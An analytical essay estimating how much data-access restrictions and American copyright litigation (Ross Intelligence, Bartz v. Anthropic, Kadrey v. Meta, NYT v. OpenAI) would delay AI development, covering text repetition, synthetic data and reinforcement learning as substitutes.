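A developer that loses text can train on the rest more times, and the delay is how long it takes for better methods to make up for whatever the model still lacks. By the most widely used formula, losing half the text would delay a developer by between a week and three months. Losing 99% of it could cause a delay of two years or more, so an opt-in rule might slow developers considerably and an opt-out rule hardly at all.

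### The stock of public text

The standard estimate, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*).

Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the average length of a page in Common Crawl, about 7,000 bytes of plain text or 1,750 tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens. From other teams' filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without weakening their models much. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They then multiplied this figure by up to five because developers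 can train on the same text more than once. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens therefore already includes repetition, and applying a repetition formula to it would count the repeats twice.

At the time of the estimate, the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, developers would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a middle estimate of 2028. It would happen sooner if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes the finished models cheaper to run. At that growth rate, a law that removed half the stock would make text run out nine and a half months sooner. Removing 8%, the share that Fan and colleagues lost to opt-outs, would make it run out five weeks sooner.

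That window has now begun, and the evidence is mixed. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan et al., 2026) states flatly that frontier developers have exhausted the high-quality public text and have to repeat it, but it cites earlier work for this and includes no count of its own. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which is still below the 50 to 200 trillion range, and the leading American developers don't publish their figures.

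A shortage of text looked closer in early 2025, when *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) collected reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. Some prominent researchers blamed the limited supply of good text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* instead attributes the pause in ever-larger runs to companies running out of chips and researchers finding more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance.

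Progress in pretraining has since sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If a shortage of text were holding OpenAI back, the loss should have levelled off. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code, so the improvement may partly reflect more or better code in the training data and is weaker evidence about prose. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers' progress stalled in 2026.

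### What a second pass is worth

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, to measure how much repeating text worsens a model's performance. In one comparison, a model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

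They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would train an equally good model:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant, estimated at 15.39 from 182 of the runs. The formula adds up the contributions of the repeats, with each worth about 6% less than the one before. The first few repeats are therefore nearly as good as new text, and later ones add less and less. However often a developer repeats its text, effective data cannot exceed U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the unique text.

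Suppose a developer plans a single pass over 10 trillion tokens, then loses half of them. It can make two passes over the remaining 5 trillion, so R is 1. The second pass is worth 5 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−1/15.39)), or 4.84 trillion tokens, which brings the total to 9.84 trillion. The developer's effective data falls by only 1.6%. If it keeps a tenth of the text and makes ten passes, it has the equivalent of 7.8 trillion tokens, or 78% of the original amount.

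A loss of text reduces effective data more if the developer was already repeating its text. A developer that makes four passes over 2.5 trillion tokens has 9.31 trillion tokens of effective data. If it loses half its text, it needs eight passes over the remaining 1.25 trillion to train on the same total. That gives 8.28 trillion tokens of effective data, or 89% of what it had before.

### From lost text to lost time

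Converting these percentages into months takes two more assumptions. The first is that developers increase parameters and text at the same rate, which usually gives the best model for a given amount of computing. The computing a training run needs is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the amount a developer can use well grows with the square of its effective data. A developer that keeps 88.9% of its effective data can make good use of 0.889², or 79%, of the computing it had planned. To build the model it wanted, it needs methods about 1.27 times as efficient.

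The other assumption is how quickly methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on one scale and used it to estimate algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the computing needed for a given capability. They estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. The delay is then:

delay in years = 2 × ln(1 ÷ share of effective data kept) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

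For the developer that went from four passes to eight, this gives a delay of 0.13 years, or about a month and a half. Because Ho and colleagues' estimate is higher than earlier ones, the table also shows the delay for a threefold yearly gain.

| Text lost | Passes before and after | Effective data kept | Delay at sixfold | Delay at threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4 to 4.3 | 99.0% | 4 days | 7 days |
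| Half | 1 to 2 | 98.4% | 7 days | 11 days |
| Half | 4 to 8 | 88.9% | 1.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 90% | 1 to 10 | 78.1% | 3.3 months | 5.4 months |
| 96% | 1 to 25 | 52.6% | 8.6 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 1 to 100 | 16.4% | 24 months | 40 months |

The top row is close to the effect of honouring today's opt-outs. The 96% row matches the share of the MINT-1T collection that the Apertus team would have lost under a strict opt-in rule. In every row the delay happens once. A developer that falls a month and a half behind stays that far behind with each new model, unless owners withdraw more text.

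### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

These figures all apply to a developer that needs all the text it has. A developer loses nothing if its permitted text still exceeds what its budget lets it train on. The Olmo team was in this position, since its pool of text was larger than its final training mix.

The formula probably overstates the delay, because squaring effective data assumes that a developer with less text also builds a smaller model. The developer could instead keep the larger model and train it on less text than is ideal for its size. In the usual formulas for loss, missing text then affects only one of two terms, and useful computing falls roughly in proportion to effective data instead of its square. That halves every delay in the table, so the month and a half becomes about 24 days. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that a developer with a fixed stock of text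 could keep enlarging its models until it had gained the equivalent of about 100 times more computing, after which progress would level off.

The sixfold figure is more doubtful because it measures savings in computing rather than text. A technique that lets a model train on the same text with half the chips does not help a developer that has plenty of chips but too little text. Under the square rule, a sixfold annual gain in computing efficiency would cut the text needed by a factor of about 2.4 each year. If the text needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be three and a half months instead of a month and a half.

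Some evidence suggests that better methods would quickly make up for lost text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see how its models were made. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, less than outsiders had tended to guess. However, Kaplan does not separate methods that save text from methods that save computing, and some algorithmic progress may consist of choosing better text, which a restriction would make harder.

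Progress may also be getting faster. An independent monitoring group found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If a field moves twice as fast, the same loss of text delays it by half as many months.

Newer measurements put the value of repeated text lower than the 2023 formula does. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared training runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text, using models of up to 361 million parameters for its main results. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes when there were 20 or fewer training tokens per parameter, and after about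 ten passes when there were 300.

Large models today are often closer to the second case. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 200 tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the amount that would have made the best use of its computing. At 300 tokens per parameter, a developer that keeps a tenth of its text and makes ten passes over it would have about 55% of its effective data instead of 78%, and the delay would rise from 3.3 months to eight. For the developer that goes from four passes to eight, the delay would be about two and a half months, assuming the value of repeats at four passes is midway between the values at two and eight.

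The bottom two rows of the table are the least reliable. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the runs that repeated text did worse than a single pass over the same text. Nearly all of these runs used many passes and little text for the size of the model. The 2023 formula cannot predict this result because it assumes extra passes never do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues left such runs out when they fitted it. A developer that tried 25 or 100 passes with ordinary methods would probably get worse results than the table suggests.

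Repeating some of the training text far more than the rest can also make a model worse. Chudnovsky and colleagues took 90% of the training tokens from text that appeared once and the other 10% from a small pool repeated many times. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at around 100 to 150 repeats, when it was no better than a model trained normally with two thirds of the computing. At sixfold yearly progress, that is a loss of 2.7 months. Developers who repeated a small stock of scarce text heavily would risk this loss, but they can avoid it by repeating a larger pool fewer times. The Olmo team repeated its mathematical pages only four or five times.

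### If the best text goes first

The formula treats every token alike, whereas owners of large, carefully edited sites refuse much more often than owners of small ones. What remains might therefore teach a model less per token. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply effective data by the relative quality of the remaining text. For the developer that loses half its text and goes from four passes to eight, the delay at sixfold progress then grows as follows:

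- 1.6 months if the remaining text is as good as the old mix;
- 3 months if it is worth 10% less per token;
- 4.6 months if it is worth 20% less;
- 11 months if it is worth half as much.

The quality of the text matters more than the quantity. A 20% fall in quality with no loss of volume would delay AI development by three months, nearly twice as long as losing half the text with no change in quality would. A campaign to slow AI would therefore achieve more by withholding a small amount of excellent text than a large amount of average text, as long as developers could not find similar text elsewhere.

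Nobody has measured the right discount for a frontier model. The small models that Fan and colleagues trained without opted-out sites showed no clear general loss, which suggests the discount for today's refusals is small. The results for openly licensed text suggest a larger one. The discount depends heavily on how steeply quality falls as a developer moves down its ranking of pages. Developers already discard most of the web, so when a good page disappears, they can replace it with the best page they had rejected. With billions of pages to choose from, the replacement may be nearly as good.

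Some kinds of text also substitute for others surprisingly well. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in program code could double the effective amount of training text, even for models tested only on ordinary language. But effective data is a measure of average performance. A model may predict text nearly as well as before and still lack the details of a disease that only a few withheld journals describe. Training on other pages more times would not supply those details.

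### Getting more out of the remaining text

A developer with strong reason to save text could also change its training methods, rather than only repeating its text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how good a model could be with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computing. With standard settings, too many passes through the text or too many parameters eventually made the model worse, because it memorised the text instead of learning general patterns.

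One remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising. The best value was about 30 times the usual one. The other was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which worked better than training one very large model. Extrapolated to unlimited computing, the two methods together did as well as the standard recipe would with 5.17 times as much text. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing, but a single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage. On mathematical text, further training an existing model with these methods on 4 billion tokens beat the usual method on 73 billion.

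If the fivefold saving held at the frontier, a developer left with 4% of its text would be in about the same position as one left with 21%, and its delay would fall from 8.6 months to less than six weeks. It is very uncertain whether the saving would hold, because a frontier run uses tens of thousands of times more text than these experiments did. The developer would also need far more computing than it had planned. A method that everyone would have adopted anyway improves models with or without the restriction, so it shortens the delay only if it helps more when text is scarce. These methods seem to do so, because they use computing to save text, and a developer with plenty of text has less reason to do that.

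Developers who repeat text to make up for a loss may run into a limit on training speed that money cannot remove. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) raised the number of useful passes over the same text from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters by having it process less text between updates. Other adjustments, such as joining documents together differently on each pass, raised the number to 32. But processing less text between updates means more updates, which have to happen one after another, so extra chips help only up to a point. Min calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text could need more than 20 years to get the full benefit.

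A developer would make larger updates, finish sooner and accept a somewhat worse model rather than wait that long, and Min's experiments show that this is possible. Still, the wait is one of the few ways a shortage of text could directly delay even a company that can buy all the chips it wants.

Using a different type of model may also help developers make do with less text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, which learn to restore text after some of it has been hidden. Diffusion models performed better in that comparison when text was scarce but computing power was not. The amount of text matters even less in the later stage of training where developers teach a model to reason from worked examples. Repeating a small set of examples at that stage can work better than a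 single pass over a larger set, according to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### Text written by other models

Developers can also make more text out of what they have. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. A small model trained on the originals and the rewrites did as well as one trained on 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80. At that rate, a developer that had lost half its text would have the equivalent of about 90% of the original amount.

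The rewriting model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on vastly more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so part of the gain may come from knowledge Llama already had. The team gives reasons to think this is not the whole explanation, but such a transfer of knowledge would help a developer facing a legal restriction, because a model it trained before the law changed could pass on some of what it learned from text that is now off limits. To prevent this, a law would have to cover the output of old models as well as the copying of pages.

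Developers can stretch a small permitted collection of text by rewriting it, but synthetic data does not seem to work without real text to start from. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested artificial sequences that contain no human language, such as nested brackets and patterns from simple grid simulations, which developers could generate without limit or permission. With only 100 million tokens of real text available, models trained entirely on repeated real text predicted language better than models trained partly on any of the artificial sequences with the same computing budget. Others had reported a benefit from such sequences, but it nearly vanished when the team gave both models better starting settings.

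### The shift to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check has been the most important substitute for scraped text in practice. The model attempts a math problem with a known answer, or writes a program that must pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Developers need problems and checking software, but the model writes most of the training text itself.

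Progress has been faster since developers began to rely on this method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to those models.

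Kaplan's post lets us compare the two routes. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models next to their scores on Anthropic's capability index. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, while GPT-4.5 came mainly from a larger pretraining effort.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
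| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o because of better pretraining. OpenAI's o3 gained 22 points with hardly any improvement in loss. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A shortage of text would have hampered GPT-4.5 but barely affected the later training that produced o3.

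Reinforcement learning cannot replace pretraining altogether, because it starts from a pretrained model. Pachocki describes the other techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from predicting a very large body of text. A developer with a weaker pretrained model would start reinforcement learning from a lower point. Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, so it could make up for missing text much more easily in mathematics and programming than in history or medicine.

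That imbalance bears on a worry raised in the early discussion of licensing in 2022, that restricting data could change what kind of AI companies build. Models that only predict text, like GPT-3, seemed relatively harmless, while agents trained by reinforcement learning to achieve goals seemed more dangerous and needed much less copyrighted text. A law meant to allow more time for safety might therefore push developers towards the riskier design. The participant who raised this was not confident in the argument, but Kaplan now makes a similar one about Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan argues that such limits would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A law that withholds text would have much the same effect, since it too makes pretraining harder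 without restricting reinforcement learning.

Caputo also raises a problem for regulators. Many AI rules use the scale of training to decide which models need supervision. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If companies make progress by other means, more of them could build powerful systems, and the amount of computing used in pretraining would be a poorer guide to which systems are dangerous.

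However, developers have already turned to reinforcement learning without any law restricting text. It gave them more capability for their money, and they would have made the change even with unlimited free text. Today's agents also differ from what people feared in 2022. They are language models with reinforcement learning added, so they keep much of what they learned from human writing. The choice between a harmless predictor and a dangerous agent no longer describes what companies build.

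A new restriction could still push developers further toward reinforcement learning, probably in proportion to the delay it threatens. An opt-out rule that delayed a developer by a few days would give it little reason to change plans. An opt-in rule that threatened a year's delay would give it a strong reason to put more money into reinforcement learning. The areas where reinforcement learning works best include programming and mathematics, which AI companies use to speed up their own research. The law would then cause the most delay in general knowledge and the least in the abilities that most worry the people who proposed it.

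## American copyright suits against Ross Intelligence and Anthropic

An American copyright suit could delay a frontier developer if a judge ordered it to stop using copyrighted text, or if it owed more in damages than it could pay. Neither happened in the two cases that have gone furthest. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that made a search tool for lawyers, closed in 2021, four years before a court ruled that it had infringed copyright. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books and kept releasing new models.

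### Ross and the Westlaw headnotes

Lawyers pay Thomson Reuters for Westlaw, a database of court opinions with added notes. Anyone may copy the opinions. But Thomson Reuters' editors also write a headnote for each important point of law in a case. Each headnote is usually no more than 800 characters long and is linked to the passage it summarises. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross to compete with Westlaw. A lawyer typed in a question in plain English, and Ross's software picked out relevant passages from about ten million opinions.

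According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Ross trained the software on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo contained one legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The contractor's staff based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes because that was easy. The passage they graded "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross in effect took both the questions and the answers from Westlaw's editors. Thomson Reuters also used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool.

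Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Ross shut its service in 2021, citing the cost of the suit. It continued to defend the case. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left the question of fair use to a jury, but he changed his mind in February 2025. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) admits that he came to his new view late and grants most of what Thomson Reuters had asked for. He found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes whose wording was so close to the memo questions that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

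The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. This was the first American appeals ruling on AI training. It did not end the case, because at this stage the parties had asked the court to decide only whether the material was original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of it was fair.

### Why Ross's copying was not fair use

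Ross argued that it had put the headnotes to a new purpose. Westlaw shows them to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only in training and showed its customers only public court opinions. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court accepted that the training step was arguably a slight difference. But the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross used the headnotes to build a product that helps lawyers find relevant law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for.

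Two groups of earlier cases did not help Ross, according to Brinsa. Google had won the right to scan whole libraries for Google Books, but its search tool does a different job from a book and may lead people to buy one. Ross, by contrast, wanted customers to leave Westlaw. It advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Software companies had also won cases after copying code they needed to make programs work together. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," and Ross did not need the headnotes because it could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions.

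Ross also pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, a figure that presumably covers all the headnotes behind its memos and not just the 2,243. The court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. The only factor in Ross's favour, and only slightly, was the nature of the headnotes, which were published and largely factual.

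Market harm counted against Ross because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Ross's side conceded at the June 2026 hearing that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user. In April 2026 the same court held that UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes, was probably making fair use of technical standards it had copied word for word, because the site published only what the law is and the standards body failed to prove that it was losing its market. UpCodes had copied whole documents and Ross only a tiny part of a database, but Ross was in the weaker position because it copied in order to replace the original.

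Bibas had gone further in 2025, writing that "data to train legal AIs" was an obvious potential market for the headnotes (quoted in Sookman, 2025). Under that reasoning, a developer harms the market just by training on text that it could have licensed. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) expected his discussion of the market to influence later judges. His reasoning would have been a powerful argument for every newspaper and publisher that sells licences, but two judges in California rejected it within five months.

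### How much the ruling matters for chatbots

The appeals court limited its decision. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's software was not generative AI, because it only returned passages that judges had already written. The decision binds trial courts only in the Third Circuit, and most of the suits against frontier developers are in California and New York.

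Interested groups have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from the ruling. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, takes their side in Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court weakened fair use and misunderstood merger, a doctrine that leaves wording unprotected when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Copyright lawyers expected to test the reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

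The court's refusal to treat training as a purpose in itself is the part of its reasoning that other judges are most likely to adopt. If they also ask what the finished product is for, a chatbot that summarises the morning's news looks like a competitor to newspapers, but it is much harder to argue that it competes with a hobbyist's blog or a forum thread about plumbing. Unlike Ross's product, which had one use, a general-purpose model has thousands. The reasoning therefore puts developers at risk mainly where they copy news, reference works and other commercial text whose readers might use a chatbot instead.

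Unlike Ross, frontier developers can also claim that they need the text. But the evidence from Apertus and the Common Pile might weaken that claim, because each good model trained without withheld text makes it harder to argue that such text is necessary. A ruling on necessity would probably not delay development much either way, since a developer that won would keep its text, and one that lost because substitutes exist could presumably use the substitutes.

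### Lawful training and an unlawful library

The court decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* by distinguishing training on books from acquiring them, a distinction forum participants had drawn in 2022. Three authors sued in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded over seven million copies of books in 2021 and 2022, mostly from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

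Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that Anthropic's training on the authors' books was fair use, calling it "quintessentially transformative" (Winters and Mechling, 2025, *Novel Ruling Offers Framework for ‘Fair Use’ of Copyrighted Material*). The authors did not claim that Claude had given its users copies of their books. Alsup also accepted the scanning of purchased books, because Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one.

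Alsup ruled that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. He treated the library as a separate use from training because Anthropic meant to keep the copies permanently and kept some even after deciding not to train on them. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as allowing AI companies to train on books they have bought legally but not on illegal copies.

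For a developer, Alsup's ruling means buying books instead of pirating them. At $20 a copy, the 482,460 books covered by the settlement would have cost less than $10 million, plus scanning. Anthropic had started buying books before the ruling, so it didn't have to stop and find a new source.

The ruling also does little to restrict ordinary scraping. A crawler that fetches a page from the owner's public website is not downloading from a pirate library, even if the owner objects to how a developer uses the copy. Site owners would have to win on the training itself, the issue on which the authors lost.

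### What Anthropic paid and what it had to destroy

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to represent other copyright owners whose books had been pirated in a class action, and the two sides agreed on settlement terms in August. Alsup has since retired, and his successor in the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the fund at $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs and fees. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

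The list of works is short compared with the seven million downloads because many of those were duplicates and the class included only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of the listed books, but it does not have to change any model. One objector wanted models deleted, and others wanted a licensing scheme, credit to sources in Claude's answers, or an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín rejected all of these requests as beyond the scope of the settlement.

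Anthropic also stated that it had not used the two pirate libraries to train any model it had released commercially. If that is true, even a judge willing to order a model deleted would have had trouble identifying which one. The owners gave up only their claims about past copying and training. They can still sue over Claude's answers, or over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

The $1.5 billion settlement was the largest copyright recovery in American history, but Anthropic was growing quickly. On 2 September 2025, a week after news of the settlement and three days before the amount became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. It reported annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) of over $5 billion. At that rate, the settlement equalled about three and a half months of revenue, a large sum for a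 company that was losing money. In February 2026 Anthropic raised another $30 billion and reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, which made the settlement equal to less than six weeks of revenue.

Anthropic could also spread the payments over about two years. AI Law Wiki lists four instalments: $300 million by 2 October 2025, another $300 million after final approval, $450 million by 25 September 2026 and $450 million a year later. Anthropic could otherwise have spent the money on computing power, so paying it may have slowed the company slightly. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, four days after Alsup gave preliminary approval, and the settlement did not require it to hold back any later model.

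The books are a small part of the text developers train on. If an average book has 100,000 words, the 482,460 works contain about 64 billion tokens, around 1% of the final mix for Olmo 3. Good books are probably more useful per token than web pages, but Anthropic was allowed to buy them.

### How fixed damages could ruin a developer

The owner of a registered work can claim statutory damages instead of compensation for an actual loss. This matters because an author whose novel was one of millions in a training set could hardly prove any loss. The jury picks an award per work from the range in the statute, and the total is that award multiplied by the number of works. A court can reduce the award below the usual minimum, to $200 per work, if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing.

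| Award per work | Total for the 482,460 works in *Bartz* |
|---|---|
| $200, for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement before costs and fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The maximum award was more than five times the $13 billion Anthropic had just raised. At $150,000 a work, damages for about 87,000 books would have used up the whole sum. A jury would probably have awarded much less than the maximum, but even a far smaller award could have seriously harmed the company, and a company normally has to post security for the judgment while it appeals.

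A company facing such a range will pay a lot to avoid a trial. Either a one-in-ten chance of owing $30,000 per work or a one-in-fifty chance of owing the maximum has an expected cost of about $1.45 billion, nearly the amount of the settlement. The risk of bankruptcy makes settling even more attractive, because a company cannot spread that risk over many trials.

The authors had reasons to settle too. They might have lost at trial. Anthropic had also asked a higher court to undo the class action, and if it had succeeded, each owner would have had to sue separately or give up. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that a multi-billion-dollar verdict "could create its own major risk for the class", because appeals judges may find that huge fixed damages for a large group violate the constitutional right to due process. The appeals would take years, during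 which Anthropic's finances might worsen, and it might be unable to pay an award as large as $72 billion.

So the threat of ruin works best as a bargaining tool, and both sides have an interest in seeing that it is never carried out. The settlement also prevented higher courts from reviewing Alsup's ruling. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that it set no precedent for the rest of the industry.

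Even a verdict large enough to bankrupt an AI developer might not delay the field much. American bankruptcy law generally lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. If the company closed anyway, others could hire its researchers and buy its computers and models. Losing the most advanced developer would set the frontier back to the level of the next one, and the leading developers have usually been months apart. A verdict could cause a longer delay only if it scared investors away from all the leading developers at once.

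Most people whose pages developers scrape cannot make this threat because they never registered their work. Book and newspaper publishers can make it, and they are also best placed to sell licences.

### Market harm in the Meta and *New York Times* cases

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same California district decided a similar case in the developer's favor, with very different reasoning. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued over the books used to train Llama. Like Anthropic, Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Alsup had treated Anthropic's library as a separate use, but Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they served, which he found highly transformative.

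Chhabria thought market harm was the most important factor and suspected that training without permission would often be illegal. A model can quickly produce large numbers of romance novels or magazine articles, which could take sales from human authors even if the model's output didn't copy a single sentence. He called this market dilution. The thirteen authors had hardly raised the argument and offered no useful evidence for it, so they lost.

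Alsup had dismissed the same worry, reasoning that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing books and that copyright does not protect authors from that. Chhabria objected that a child cannot produce competing works on anything like the scale that a model can.

| Possible harm to the market | *Ross* | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product replaces the original work | Yes | Authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies | No evidence; Llama repeated at most 50 words of any book |
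| Owners lose fees for training licences | Counted by the trial judge | Rejected | Rejected |
| New works flood the market | Not at issue | Rejected | Accepted in principle, but not proved |

The third row, dilution, matters most for frontier models. A developer can easily prevent direct replacement by training the model not to repeat its sources, and both California judges thought it circular to count licence fees, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair. Dilution, however, follows from a model's ability to write well. If courts accepted this argument, a developer could not defeat it by adding a filter, and the owners' case would grow stronger as the model improved.

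To prove dilution, however, authors would have to show that AI-written books were reducing sales of their own books, which would probably require detailed sales data and expert testimony. The effect will also differ by type of writing. Chhabria doubted that a flood of AI fiction would hurt famous novelists much, and thought newspapers might be more exposed. His ruling bound only the thirteen authors, so others can still sue with better evidence. It also left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them.

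Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to think that a victory for authors would stop AI. He wrote that these products were expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, so companies that needed the books would find a way to pay for them. Ross, by contrast, had warned the Third Circuit that a ruling against it would stall AI development, and companies have often made similar arguments in court.

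*The New York Times v. OpenAI* is a stronger test of market harm. The newspaper sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from Times articles almost word for word. The Times can point to income from subscriptions and licences that a chatbot might reduce. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed, and the courts combined the case with suits by other newspapers and authors.

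The case moved slowly after that. In January 2026, two years after the newspaper sued, Stein was still settling disputes about evidence and had not ruled on fair use. That month he upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 since the suit began. It could do so because an American copyright suit does not stop a defendant from training models while the case is pending, unless the copyright owner obtains a preliminary injunction.

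If the *Times* wins, OpenAI could owe a great deal of money. It would also have to license the newspaper's articles, leave them out of later models or risk another suit. Fan and colleagues' small models lost little performance when trained without news publishers' articles, and copies or summaries of many articles would remain elsewhere on the web. A court order covering one newspaper would therefore be unlikely to delay a model, though a ruling that all commercial text needs a licence would be much more serious.

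### Small firms and large ones

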